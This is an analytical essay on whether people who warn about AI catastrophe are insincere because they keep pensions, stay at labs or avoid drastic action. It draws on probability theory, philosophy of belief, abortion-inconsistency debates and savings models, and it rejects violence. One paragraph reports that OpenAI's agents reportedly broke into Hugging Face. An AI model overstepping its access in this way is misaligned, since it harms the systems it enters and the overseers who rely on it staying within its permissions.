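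The example also favors the critic in one respect, because it compares sincere speakers with people who are not worried at all. Cowen makes the milder suggestion that the worriers have some fear, but less than they say. Suppose the alternative is that the speaker's real credence is 3%, and that 92% of people at 3% pay into pensions. Learning that the speaker pays into a pension then lowers the listener's confidence that the speaker really holds 10% only from 50% to 48%. People at 3% and people at 10% live in much the same way, so paying into a pension is weak evidence of which credence someone holds, although the difference matters a lot to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

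Critics can point to more than a pension, since the worrier may also have a mortgage, a college fund, an index fund and no plan to move to the country. This is the best case for the charge against someone with a moderate credence, and it deserves more attention than it gets. If these five pieces of evidence were independent, and each as weak as the pension, together they would take a listener from 50% down to 36%. But they overlap, because someone who sees a 90% chance of survival has the same reason for the mortgage, the college fund and the pension. A critic who has already counted the pension therefore learns little from the other two.

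### If staying counts against sincerity, leaving counts for it

In the pension example, 15 of the 100 sincere speakers and 5 of the 100 insincere ones do not save. A listener who learns that a speaker who puts the risk at 10% has no pension should raise their confidence in the speaker's sincerity from 50% to 75%. For a speaker who puts the risk at 95%, the listener's confidence should be 93%.

A critic can't accept the first half of the calculation and refuse the second. Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*; textbooks call it the law of total expectation. If S is the claim that the speaker is sincere and E is the pension, then

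P(S) = P(S given E) × P(E) + P(S given not-E) × P(not-E)

A listener's confidence before a discovery must equal the average of their confidence after each possible discovery, weighted by how probable each one is. If one of two possible discoveries would lower the listener's confidence, the other must raise it. In the example, a speaker at 10% has a 90% chance of turning out to have a pension, which would lower the listener's confidence to about 47%, and a 10% chance of having none, which would raise it to 75%. The weighted average is 50%, where the listener started.

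Yudkowsky illustrates the error with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took either a wicked or a good life as proof of a woman's guilt, because they believed witches put on a show of virtue. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof.

Parts of the reaction to Coxon came close to this. Critics told the researchers who stayed at Anthropic that nobody who believed the warning would stay, while The Daily Wire called the episode that began with Coxon's exit "an op". Different critics can hold these two views without contradiction, but a single critic who treats staying as proof of insincerity and leaving as proof of a publicity stunt is using a test that no researcher could pass. Defenders make the opposite mistake if they treat both leaving and staying as signs of sincerity,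 crediting the first to courage and the second to a sense of duty.

Resigning can be much stronger evidence about a researcher's sincerity than staying is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of sincere researchers and 1% of insincere ones resign in a given year. A resignation raises a listener's confidence that the researcher is sincere from 50% to 83%, because resignations are rare and much more common among the sincere. Staying another year lowers it only to 49%. Ten years of staying would lower it to 40%, if each year brings a fresh decision. But a critic who thinks Coxon's resignation showed little has to think that Hubinger's staying for a year shows even less, unless nearly all sincere researchers would resign.

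A resignation shows that something weighed heavily on a person, but it shows less clearly what that was. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning, The Independent suggested that the most potent part of his statement might be "the response he has chosen", which was to consider a poetry degree and withdraw from view for a while. This unusual conduct is consistent with real alarm, but also with exhaustion or having enough money to stop working. Cautious conduct also doesn't show that a person thinks the danger is likely. The encyclopedia uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of a man who believes that his ladder is stable but checks it anyway, because so much depends on it. Someone who gives up a career to work on AI safety might likewise think a catastrophe quite improbable and still think the work worth doing.

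Yudkowsky notes that scientists write down their predictions in advance for this reason. Critics who make the charge could do the same, though hardly any do. Before looking at a researcher's life, they would state what a sincere person with that credence would do and how much each possible finding would change their minds.

### Between lying and full belief

So far the example has included only sincere and insincere speakers. Real people can fall between the two in several ways, and these have different implications for the charge's three conclusions: that the speaker's real credence is lower than the stated one, that the speaker is lying, and that the risk is small.

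The most familiar explanation for a gap between belief and conduct is weakness of will, as in Aikin's example of a vegetarian who gives in to a plate of ribs. A researcher who thinks they should resign but stays for the money may still believe the risk is as high as they say, and their weakness has no bearing on whether the danger exists. But this explanation fits only people who admit they are falling short. Anthropic defends its work as a calculated bet, so it can't also claim weakness of will. Researchers who think staying is right disagree with their critics about what believing in the risk requires them to do.

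Schwitzgebel describes people whose considered judgement fails to guide their conduct. Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet Black students never seem bright to her, and her surprise at their good work affects her grading. Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed for a month, but drives towards it the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet and Ben have these beliefs or that they lack them. He compares them to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Whether to call it stable depends on whether someone wants to play a game on it or print a dissertation.

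Many worriers may be like this. Ben resembles a researcher who set up a standing order for pension contributions years before starting to worry and has left it running. A researcher's stated credence may be the best guide to whether they will sign a petition, while their past conduct may better predict whether they will resign. Schwitzgebel adds that a single number often describes such a mixed state poorly. If he is right, there may be no single real figure, so it is misleading to say that the researcher's "real" credence is 3% and the stated 10% is false. The accusation of lying fails, since Juliet means what she says, but Schwitzgebel would still allow critics to complain that the belief is incomplete. He thinks people rightly rebuke those who don't work to bring their lives into line with their judgements, and he includes himself, since he says he values family over work and still comes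 home late.

In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, Darrell Rowbottom explains such cases differently, by proposing that a person's credence changes with the setting. A researcher might sincerely have a p(doom) of 10% in a seminar and 1% while choosing a mortgage. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves no way to describe someone's overall attitude, such as what Juliet believes about race while she is mowing the lawn. This matters here because a listener who hears a p(doom) wants to know the speaker's overall attitude. If Rowbottom is right, the seminar figure is honest but a poor summary of what the researcher believes across settings.

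In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2007) explains the gap by adding a second mental state. An "alief" is an automatic cluster of associations, feelings and urges set off by a person's surroundings. Her main example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway extending 70 feet from the rim. Visitors who step onto it believe that it will hold, or they would stay off. Some still cling to the side because the view beneath their feet triggers an alief, roughly: a long way down, not safe, get off. Gendler argues that they don't doubt the glass, haven't forgotten that it is safe, and aren't deceiving themselves or anyone else. Someone who sets their watch five minutes fast is in a similar state when they look at it and hurry, despite knowing the real time.

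Worried researchers would be the Skywalk visitors in reverse. They believe they are in danger, but the office, the salary and the school run make them feel safe. An alief of this kind could answer critics who ask why the researchers seem so calm. It is a much weaker answer to critics who ask why they work where they do, because in Gendler's account belief still governs what people bet on, what they conclude when they reason, and the overall pattern of their conduct. A decision to join a lab or buy a house belongs with these.

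There is also some doubt about whether aliefs exist. In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Schwitzgebel thinks she separates habit from reason too sharply, since habits often respond to evidence and considered opinions often don't. Kwong's approach seems the better starting point for assessing the charge. Critics and defenders should ask what a researcher wants, and what the researcher thinks quitting would achieve, before supposing that a hidden mental state is involved.

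A less flattering possibility is that the stated credence signals group membership. The encyclopedia reports Neil Van Leeuwen's distinction between "mundane" beliefs, which guide everyday action, and "groupish" ones, which signal membership of a group whether or not they are true. In some AI circles, a high p(doom) may be partly a groupish belief. People who hold it this way are not lying, but a listener would be wrong to treat their number as a forecast, so Cowen's conclusion would hold for them. Conduct is a reasonable way to look for such cases, because a groupish belief should show more in what people say to one another than in private decisions that require a sacrifice.

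### Convinced but not afraid

People who worry about AI themselves describe a gap between what they believe and what they feel. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that the argument for AI risk had persuaded him long before it felt real. He pictured flames and charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, but when he tried to picture nano-bots for AI, he couldn't. He met many others whose "head was convinced, but not their gut".

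Carlsmith concedes to the critics that people who say they believe something, but don't feel or act as if they do, should "stop and wonder". He once took his own lack of fear as an important sign that the argument for AI risk might be wrong. He now gives it less weight because his gut feelings have a poor record. He had expected language models to improve fast, for example, and part of him was still surprised when they did. Similarly, young men who enlisted in past wars might have said that the trenches would be terrible and still been shocked by them. Most people know that they will die but don't feel it until a doctor gives them a date, and their calm is not evidence that they are immortal.

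A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, gives the critics more support. Its author works for an organisation focused on AI safety and used to give a p(doom) of 5 to 15%. The author now admits that the number was based on "vibes", that "deep down" they doubted that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible within a few years, and that they "didn't do that much about it" when they had earlier found a frightening essay convincing. Cowen suspects almost exactly this of people like the author. This is a single case, and people who write such confessions are probably not typical, but it shows that stated credences in this field can be higher than the ones people act on.

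Other people who worry about AI risk may deliberately avoid feeling afraid. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* advises some people, particularly those who can act on a belief without feeling it, not to try to feel it, for the sake of their mental health. Someone who follows this advice will look calm however likely they think a catastrophe is, so a critic can't infer their beliefs from their calm, but might still infer something from their decisions.

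### When private doubt is evidence about the risk

If a critic shows that a speaker believes in AI risk less strongly than they claim, how much should that change a listener's view of AI?

Evidence that a speaker is insincere usually just removes the support their testimony gave. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a listener would put the risk at 4% without the speaker's testimony and at 10% if they were sure the speaker was sincere. If they think there is a 50% chance that the speaker is sincere, they put the risk at 7%. Learning about the pension lowers that chance to 47% and the listener's estimate of the risk to about 6.8%. Even proof of insincerity would lower the estimate only to 4%, where it would have been without the testimony.

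To go below 4%, the listener needs a reason to think that the speaker knows something reassuring. When a passenger calls a plane unsafe and then boards it, his conduct reveals something about him but is not evidence about the engines. If a mechanic who has just inspected the engines says the same and then boards with his children, his conduct is evidence that the engines are sound, and it should still count despite what he says. The mechanic has information about the engines that other people lack, and he would have acted differently if he had found a crack.

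Nothing in Bloom's story suggests that the professor has inside knowledge of AI. Even if his savings proved that he did not believe his own 99% estimate, they would not be evidence that AI is safe. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI do have inside knowledge, since they work with models that the public has not seen. Their private doubts about the risk can therefore be evidence that it is lower, and critics are right to watch their conduct more closely than that of professors.

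The inference is still weak in most cases. Lab staff know how present systems behave under test, but Hubinger fears later ones, which nobody has inspected. Their conduct is also evidence only if it depends on what they know. If researchers would keep their pensions whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 3% or 10%, then keeping them doesn't show which estimate they hold, however much they have seen. A change in conduct would be stronger evidence. If several people who had resigned in alarm asked for their jobs back after a private look at the newest models, but said in public that they were as worried as ever, outsiders would have good reason to doubt those statements.

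The forum post's writer once had doubts about AI risk that should not have reassured anyone. The writer now thinks they came from a "lack of technical understanding" and a wish for a position that was emotionally bearable. The doubts ended with public news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The writer also complains that OpenAI disclosed such things only when outsiders forced it to. If that is right, a lab can carry on as normal while it holds information that would alarm the public, and its staff's ordinary routines are poor evidence that they have seen nothing to worry about.

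## What a sincere believer would be expected to do

The charge assumes that anyone who believed the warning would do some particular thing. Philosophers have examined this kind of assumption most fully in a dispute about abortion. Many opponents of abortion hold that a human being is a person from conception, with the same moral standing as an adult. Critics reply that people who believed this would live differently. Simkulet (2021), in *The Moral Significance of Abortion Inconsistency Arguments*, cites estimates that more than 60% of pregnancies end in miscarriage. If every embryo is a person, miscarriage is a catastrophe, yet the critics see little sign that opponents of abortion treat it as one. Few of these opponents adopt the frozen embryos left over from fertility treatment, either. Some critics conclude that opponents of abortion don't really think embryos are persons.

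*Prolife hypocrisy* (Colgrove, Blackshaw and Rodger 2020) calls these "inconsistency arguments" and raises four objections to them: opponents of abortion are a varied group, they hold other beliefs that may explain their conduct, they can act on their beliefs in ways the critic has not considered, and proving them hypocrites would not show that abortion is permissible. Some of these objections are more useful than others in defending people who worry about AI.

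### "Would" and "should"

The objection about diversity is the easiest to meet. The philosopher Joshua Shaw replied that academic critics already allow for it, because they address only people who oppose abortion for a stated reason. Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger (2022), in *Why inconsistency arguments fail*, set out his version:

1. If these people oppose abortion because of A, they would do Z.
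2. They do not do Z.
3. So they do not oppose abortion because of A.

Critics make the same charge against people who oppose abortion. Blackshaw and colleagues accept that many of these critics target a specific reason for opposing it, but they rewrite the argument to say that people who oppose abortion for reason A *should* do Z and are inconsistent if they don't. This version doesn't show whether those people hold the belief. To conclude that they don't hold it, a critic must also assume that people do what they think they should, and few people manage that all the time.

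The diversity objection defeats complaints about AI "doomers" in general, because that label covers both people who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 99%. It does not answer a complaint about a particular researcher who has published a probability and a time span.

### Other beliefs

An opponent of abortion may think that killing is much worse than letting someone die, or that medicine can't yet prevent most miscarriages. Either belief would explain why they campaign against abortion and not against miscarriage. Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger (2021), in *Inconsistency arguments still do not matter*, add that such a belief removes the inconsistency even if it is mistaken. A critic who disputes the belief is discussing abortion rather than the people who oppose it. In their reply to Shaw, they apply the same argument to the critics, who value adult lives but don't lobby for research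 to prevent ageing. It would be silly to infer that these critics don't really care whether adults die.

Simkulet doubts that "we can't prevent it" is a good enough answer. He quotes the philosopher Amy Berg, who points out that AIDS went from a mysterious epidemic to a manageable condition in a couple of decades, and that people don't respond to a horrible disease by giving up on research. He wants to see beliefs that would justify the actual level of indifference, not just somewhat less effort.

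Both points apply to AI. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, the blogger Internet of Bugs, who thinks the fear of superintelligence is unfounded, overlooks what else believers think. The blogger argues that believers stop reasoning too early. If they really feared superintelligence, they should want "our side" to build it first, almost whatever the sacrifice, because a worldwide ban would be impossible to pass or verify and only one superintelligence can compete with another. But many worried people don't share those premises. They think that governments could enforce a ban by controlling specialised chips, and that a superintelligence built by "our side" would be as uncontrollable as any other, so it makes sense for them to oppose the race. Newport expects a believer to stop building AI, while this blogger expects one to build it faster, so at least one of them is wrong about what the belief requires.

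Simkulet's point limits how far worriers can use this defence. Believing that nothing they do would help may explain why a worried accountant doesn't act, but it doesn't explain a lack of interest in whether anything would help. If someone claims a high p(doom) but has never looked into that question, their belief has oddly little effect on what they do.

### The man with the sandwich

The third objection is that people can act on a belief in many ways. An opponent of abortion might lobby for stricter fertility laws instead of adopting an embryo. Simkulet replies with a story in which Jack is in a room with a starving child and has a sandwich to spare. When asked to give it up, Jack says he will do better by raising awareness. He posts pictures of the child and sets up a donation page while the child dies. Jack has found another way to act, but it doesn't replace giving the child the sandwich.

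Blackshaw and colleagues think a fairer story would put Jack in a room with 100 children in various kinds of danger and give him enough resources to save one. If he saves one, it would be unfair to say he didn't care about the other 99. Simkulet answers that this assumes Jack is already doing all he can. If somebody offers to show Jack how to save three children with the same resources, he should at least listen.

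The disagreement is about how easy the neglected action is. Shaw similarly says that some beliefs come with "minimally required actions" that nothing else can replace. Blackshaw and colleagues agree in principle but think it is hard to show that any particular action is one of them. They note that a doctor who treats chronic pain instead of cancer hasn't stopped believing that cancer patients' lives matter.

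Most people who worry about AI are more like the second Jack. Nothing a worried professor can do would help as surely as a sandwich helps a starving child, so it is reasonable to choose among writing, teaching, donating and campaigning. The head of an AI lab is closer to the first Jack. If Newport is right that labs could stop racing to strengthen unsupervised agents while giving up almost nothing, doing so seems comparable to giving the child the sandwich, and publishing another essay about the danger is no substitute.

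In another of Simkulet's cases, Jacqueline becomes pregnant, is persuaded that embryos are persons, and starts campaigning for them. When her doctor says she can't safely continue both the campaign and the pregnancy, she has an abortion, reasoning that her campaign will save more embryos than the one she loses. If "I am acting on my belief in another way" were always a good defence, it would excuse her too. A lab that builds the technology it warns about, in order to make that technology safer, reasons in the same way. Its reasoning may be sound, but the lab needs evidence that the benefits are real, and pointing out that there are other ways to act on a belief isn't enough.

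In an earlier reply, *The inconsistency argument*, Simkulet says that these inconsistencies are best understood as moral dilemmas. People who notice one must either do more or give up the position. He thinks opponents of abortion fail to act because of "resolvable confusion", and he does not infer that they are lying about their beliefs. Blackshaw (2020), who disagrees with Simkulet, concedes in *Are prolifers hypocritical?* that such arguments have helped opponents of abortion think through what their beliefs imply. The charge can do the same for someone who quotes a p(doom) of 20% without asking what follows from it. They may find that they should do more, or that they never really believed the 20% estimate.

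### Where the comparison breaks down

The fourth objection, that hypocrisy doesn't show the belief is false, is less useful to people who worry about AI. A researcher's 10% risk estimate is partly testimony that others have to take on trust, whereas nobody has to take an activist's word that abortion is wrong.

The two cases also differ in probability and self-interest. Opponents of abortion think that deaths are certain and happening now, whereas Hubinger thinks the deaths he fears probably won't happen, which makes drastic action less appropriate for him. But he also thinks he might be among the dead, so in addition to concern for others he has a selfish reason to act, which an opponent of abortion lacks. Critics can fairly expect more from people who say their own lives are at risk, but only where an individual can reduce that risk.

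### Cohen's rich egalitarians

Many worried researchers want governments, or the whole industry, to slow AI down. It isn't obvious what this commits one person to do while nobody else is slowing down. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the same problem about money in *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, a lecture subtitled "If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?" It concerns people who think the state should redistribute wealth but who keep their own while it fails to. Cohen included himself, since he earned well and gave away only a small fraction. He recalled a radio phone-in from the 1970s with Harold Lever, a millionaire Labour politician, when the party was close to insolvency. A caller asked why Lever didn't pay off the debt himself, since he would still have plenty left. Lever and the host treated the question as ridiculous, and Lever never answered it.

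Cohen does not doubt that rich egalitarians believe in equality, because he thinks it is "as easy as pie" to do what one believes is wrong. He also thinks people can reveal a belief without acting on it, for example by sincerely criticizing others or regretting their own conduct, particularly when they have something to lose by saying so. He is puzzled by those who keep their money and say they are living up to their principles. They need a justification, which shows that they have no duty to give the money away. An excuse isn't enough, because someone who offers one admits the duty and asks for leniency. Researchers who say that staying at a lab is right also need a justification.

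Several of the justifications that Cohen examines have close equivalents in the AI debate. One is that a single person's money would make too little difference to matter. He replies that helping twenty people out of misery matters even if five million remain. A similar reply applies to extinction because, although nobody can save only twenty people from it, people can reduce its probability by small amounts. If one person's work lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in a hundred million, it would save about 80 lives on average, out of roughly eight billion. So a worried person can't excuse inaction by saying that their effect would be tiny. They have to think that it would be zero or harmful, or that the effort would demand too much of them. Cohen also points out that rich egalitarians who already give a little can hardly say that a larger gift would be too small to bother with. Similarly,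 researchers who sign open letters can hardly call other individual efforts pointless.

Another justification comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thinks that equality is the state's duty. If the state fails in it, citizens must try to change the state's policy, but they need not make up for the failure with their own money. Cohen doubts this account of equality, but it is more convincing when applied to AI, because only governments or the labs together could bring about a global slowdown. On Dworkin's view, a worried person still has a duty to press for one. A critic can therefore rightly call someone inconsistent if they have a high p(doom) but have never voted, written, donated or argued for a slowdown, even if they are right not to resign.

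The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that it is unreasonable to expect people to give voluntarily what they would willingly pay in tax. One of his two reasons was that giving voluntarily strains the will. Cohen thinks this strain is slight, because a person can sign one bank order and then forget about it. Nagel's other reason, which Cohen thinks has some substance, was that people who give alone fall behind their peers, and so do their children. This second reason resembles the AI labs' complaint that whoever slows down alone will lose the race.

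Cohen's reply about the will suggests a test for the labs. He imagines a voter handed a ballot paper and a bank order. The vote counts only if it decides the election for the Equality Party, and the bank order takes effect only if that party loses. Both would cost the voter the same, so someone prepared to vote for the party can't refuse to sign the order on the grounds that giving takes too much willpower. Similarly, a lab that says it would slow down if its rivals did could sign a binding promise now to do so, which would take effect only once the rivals have signed and outsiders can verify that they are complying. The lab would give up little unless the others joined, so if it refused to sign, it would find it hard to go on blaming the competition.

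The last justification is that giving the money away would be counterproductive, because wealth brings access to powerful people who could help the poor. Cohen says it would be "sheer dogmatism" to rule this out in every case. Lab employees who stay to influence their employers make much the same claim.

Cohen leaves his question open. Pleasants (2023), in *If You're an Egalitarian … So What?*, reports that many critics find Cohen's view of justice too demanding, but that few have discussed the rich egalitarian at all. Cohen's argument applies most strongly to people who benefit from what they condemn. He thinks it is hard to deny that they have some duty to give up the proceeds of an injustice when doing so would help its victims. A lab researcher with valuable shares is in roughly that position, unlike a computer science teacher who owns a house.

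### Why worried people do not turn to violence

Some critics expect much more than donations or a resignation. In the version Goedecke described, a true believer would be attacking data centres. Most people accept that force can be justified to save innocent lives, and worried researchers say that a few identifiable companies are putting everyone's life at risk. If the researchers are right, the critic argues, the case for force is as strong as it has ever been, and people who respond with blog posts can't mean what they say. The argument looks strongest against someone nearly certain of extinction, because if everyone will die anyway, it seems that no side effect could be worse and anything that might work would be worth trying.

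In 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a partisan newsletter article, argued that people who consistently apply the worriers' risk calculations will eventually commit extreme acts. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) reported that the suspect's manifesto cited Amodei's 25% estimate, but said Amodei bore no responsibility for the violence. Police also made arrests over a reported shooting near the house two days later. When Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* covered that incident, the initial suspects had been released and police were still investigating.

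These articles blame the warnings for encouraging violence, whereas people who make the charge treat the lack of violence as a sign that the warnings are insincere. If frightening language encourages unstable people, that is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. Both complaints also depend on the assumption that violence is the natural result of believing the warning, which writers worried about AI reject for several reasons.

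Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that violence would fail, because stopping one company, one researcher or one country's data centre would not change the overall course of AI development. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that it would also do damage. Worse people might end up making the decisions, news coverage would shift from the technical risk to crime, and lab staff would come to see safety advocates as enemies. These predictions are unproven but plausible, and the critic's calculation depends on their being wrong. The expected benefit of an act is how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by what is at stake. If violence makes catastrophe more likely, higher stakes strengthen the case against it. This holds whether someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% or 99%, because even a 1% chance of survival is worth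 protecting.

A critic can still ask what the worriers would do if violence did work. Someone whose only objection is practical has no good answer. Most people also believe there are limits on what one person may do to another, even when the stakes are high. *The Scourges*, a paper defending opponents of abortion, argues that the wrongness of killing is largely unrelated to its consequences. Opponents of abortion believe that people are being killed now, in large numbers. Very few of them respond with violence, and it would be perverse to treat only those few as sincere.

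The critic's arithmetic also assumes that a believer must do whatever produces the best result. Cohen notes that only a minority of philosophers hold that view. Without it, believing that AI is dangerous doesn't imply that violence is justified. The inference is even weaker for someone who puts the risk at 10%, since they think there is a 90% chance that the people they attacked would not have brought about a catastrophe. Ordinary accounts of self-defence require a threat that is imminent and can't be met in any other way, and a disputed forecast about future machines doesn't come close to meeting that standard.

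Worried writers also argue that if every lab continues because the others do, the remedy has to be a law that binds all of them. Yudkowsky wants a treaty under which the chips needed for large AI systems would sit in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He admits that this involves force, but says it would be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", as the force behind any law should be. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, took a similar position after the attack on Altman's home. He says that people like him do act as if the danger is urgent, that they reject lawless violence, and that they accept force as a last resort against serious violations of an established government policy. His guest, the engineer John Alioto, argued that Yudkowsky's language had helped to create the situation. Opponents may reasonably think such a treaty reckless,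 since enforcing it could lead to conflict between states. But most people can easily distinguish support for law enforcement, even by military means, from support for private attacks.

The campaign group PauseAI condemned the violence, and another group, Stop AI, denied any involvement, according to Dossier. The post *You can't trust violence* urges people who worry about AI to keep advocating nonviolence and to denounce anyone who encourages violence. It also admits that nobody can fully control the direction of a voluntary movement.

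Anyone who took this version of the charge as advice would do something wrong. Colgrove and colleagues observe that an inconsistency argument can succeed by persuading people to act on their belief, which may be the opposite of what the critic wants. In their example, opponents of abortion become more active. Here, a frightened person might conclude that sincerity requires violence. Critics will reply, fairly, that they only aim to show how absurd the belief is. But most of them presumably think that such attacks would be wrong even if the danger were real. If so, they already know why a decent person who believed in the danger would not carry one out. Nearly all sincere believers refrain from violence, and so do nearly all insincere ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and refraining is almost no evidence about whether someone is sincere.

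### Four questions about any X

Before treating a believer's failure to do X as evidence of insincerity, a critic should ask whether X would work, whether it is permissible, whether this person is the one who should do it, given their position and what others are doing, and whether there is a better option. The critic has to answer from the believer's point of view, because people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are mistaken. Whether the believer's answers are reasonable is also worth debating, but it is a separate question from whether the believer is sincere.

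| X | Would it work? | Is it permissible? | Is it this person's to do? | Is there a better option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against labs | No, and it would probably raise the risk | No | No | Lawful campaigning |
| Building superintelligence first | Only if the builder could control it | Doubtful, since it endangers everyone | Only a lab could | A treaty, if one can be enforced |
| One lab pausing alone | Disputed | Yes | Yes, for its leaders | Perhaps a promise conditional on rivals |
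| Arguing publicly for a slowdown | It might help | Yes | Yes, for most worried people | Perhaps, but few that rule it out |

If X fails any of the four tests, a sincere person has a reason not to do it. If X passes them all and the person still doesn't do it, that needs explaining. Critics can fairly object to some omissions on this basis, but these tend to be less dramatic than the ones they choose. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains about tone. He says Hubinger announced a possible extinction like "a fun little factoid". The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year at perhaps 20%, and Wennerberg thinks the danger was hidden among dry qualifications, both in Shlegeris's remarks and in the forecast he was discussing. The criticism is fair, because speaking plainly and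 gravely would be easy for either man, would harm nobody and might help people understand the warning. But Wennerberg still thinks the researchers are sincere, and he is probably right, since researchers write drily about most things, even those that frighten them.

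## Saving for retirement and having children

When Bloom asked the computer science professor about his pension and his children's education, he suspected that the man lived like everybody else, but some people who fear AI do not. In Wong (2025), *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic, Nate Soares says he puts nothing into his 401(k), the tax-favoured retirement account that many American employers offer, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason. He expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people are still here at all.

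One forum post is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. Elsewhere on forums for people worried about AI, a 34-year-old writes that retirement saving is becoming less of a priority and that they will spend the money now instead. Another person sought counselling after concluding that advanced AI was about twenty years closer than they had thought. They still save for retirement, but they spend more freely, throw parties, donate only to work on reducing extinction risk, and are changing careers to work on AI.

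Other people admit to changing very little. One researcher, who works on detecting new pathogens, accounts for rapid AI progress when planning that work but ignores it at home. The researcher saves for retirement, used past utility prices to decide whether to buy solar panels, and is bringing up children essentially for "the world of the recent past". This is the kind of gap critics have in mind, although the researcher volunteered it.

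People who have given up their pensions are further exceptions to premise 3, that believers do not do X. These stories don't show how common such people are, since people who have rearranged their lives have more to write about. It is also unclear whether the people who still save are doing anything odd, because that depends on how much a sincere believer should save.

### What a rational saver would do

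The first step is to turn a credence into a hazard rate, the chance per year of catastrophe given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for t years is e^(−ht). For a 10% risk over ten years, e^(−10h) must equal 0.9, so h is about 1.05% a year. A 50% risk over ten years gives 6.9% a year, and a 95% risk gives 30%.

Economists have a standard rule for how people should spread their spending over their lives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use a version known as the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey who measured beliefs by bets. They treat the risk of extinction as an additional reason to prefer the present to the future. Rearranged to describe one person's spending, the rule is

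g = (r − ρ − h) / γ

Here g is the rate at which the person's spending grows each year, r is the real interest rate (the return on savings after inflation), and h is the hazard rate. Impatience, ρ (rho), is how much less the person values a pleasure for each year they have to wait for it. Finally, γ (gamma) is how fast extra spending loses its value as a person gets richer. If γ is 2, someone who spends twice as much gets only a quarter of the benefit from one more dollar.

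Savers earn a return of r by waiting, but they discount later spending for impatience (ρ) and for the risk of dying before they can spend the money (h). If r is greater than ρ + h, spending growth (g) is positive, so they should spend less now and more later. If r is less than ρ + h, they should spend more now and less later.

The rule also gives the level of spending. A person who plans for an indefinite future can afford to spend (r − g) times their wealth this year, where wealth includes both their savings and the present value of their future earnings. The table assumes that r is 4%, ρ is 2% and γ is 2. Its last column covers people who think the danger will be over in ten years, perhaps because humanity will by then have either learned to control superintelligence or gone extinct.

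| Risk over ten years | Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 30 years if the danger continues | Yearly spending out of wealth if the danger continues | Yearly spending if it ends after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 73% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 12.5% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 30% | 1 in 8,000 | 18% | 9.8% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should spend slightly more than someone who isn't worried. At 95%, they should spend three to six times as much. At 50%, the amount depends heavily on how long the danger lasts, so a critic can't judge that person's spending without asking how long they expect it to last.

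A more realistic example is a 35-year-old with no savings who will earn the same salary for 30 years and then live for another 25. Under the same assumptions, with no state pension and no risk from AI, this person would save about 35% of their salary in the first year. If the danger continues indefinitely, a 10% risk over ten years lowers that to 28%. At 50%, the person would stop saving and want to borrow, and at 95% they would want to spend three times their salary, which no bank would finance.

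A person with a 10% credence in AI catastrophe should still save for retirement, but about a fifth less than a neighbour without that worry. An outsider would have trouble noticing the difference, because people's savings vary far more than that for other reasons, such as rent and temperament. Saving normally is therefore much more consistent with a 10% credence than with a 95% one. Soares has stopped contributing to retirement savings, as critics say a believer would.

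Some people worried about AI have proposed a similar rule. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests estimating the probability that transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) will not arrive before one retires, and saving that percentage of the normal amount. If the rule counted only extinction, someone who put the risk at 10% per decade and had 30 years until retirement would save 73% of the normal amount, fairly close to the 80% in the example of the 35-year-old. But the rule treats savings as useless if transformative AI arrives before retirement, even if people survive.

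Paying into a retirement account does not prove that a person expects to grow old. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* drew replies saying that the money is "less locked up" than it sounds. American savers can withdraw their own contributions from some accounts without paying more tax, and can take regular payments from them before retirement age. The accounts also offer some protection in bankruptcy. A person who doubts that they will reach 60 might use one as an ordinary savings account with tax advantages. Contributions are therefore weaker evidence that people who say they are worried about AI don't believe it, though few savers probably plan their withdrawals this carefully.

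### Surviving rich, or surviving without a job

AI could change the value of retirement savings even if it doesn't cause extinction. Hendrycks expects automation, which could make savings either useless or essential for people who live through it.

If AI made the world much richer, people who expected a fair share of the wealth would have little reason to save now. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. At that rate, total income would be nearly 14 times larger after a decade. A participant in the forum discussion *Rational retirement plans* suggests planning for only the next 20 years, arguing that money will bring almost no benefit once anyone can live as well as the wealthy do.

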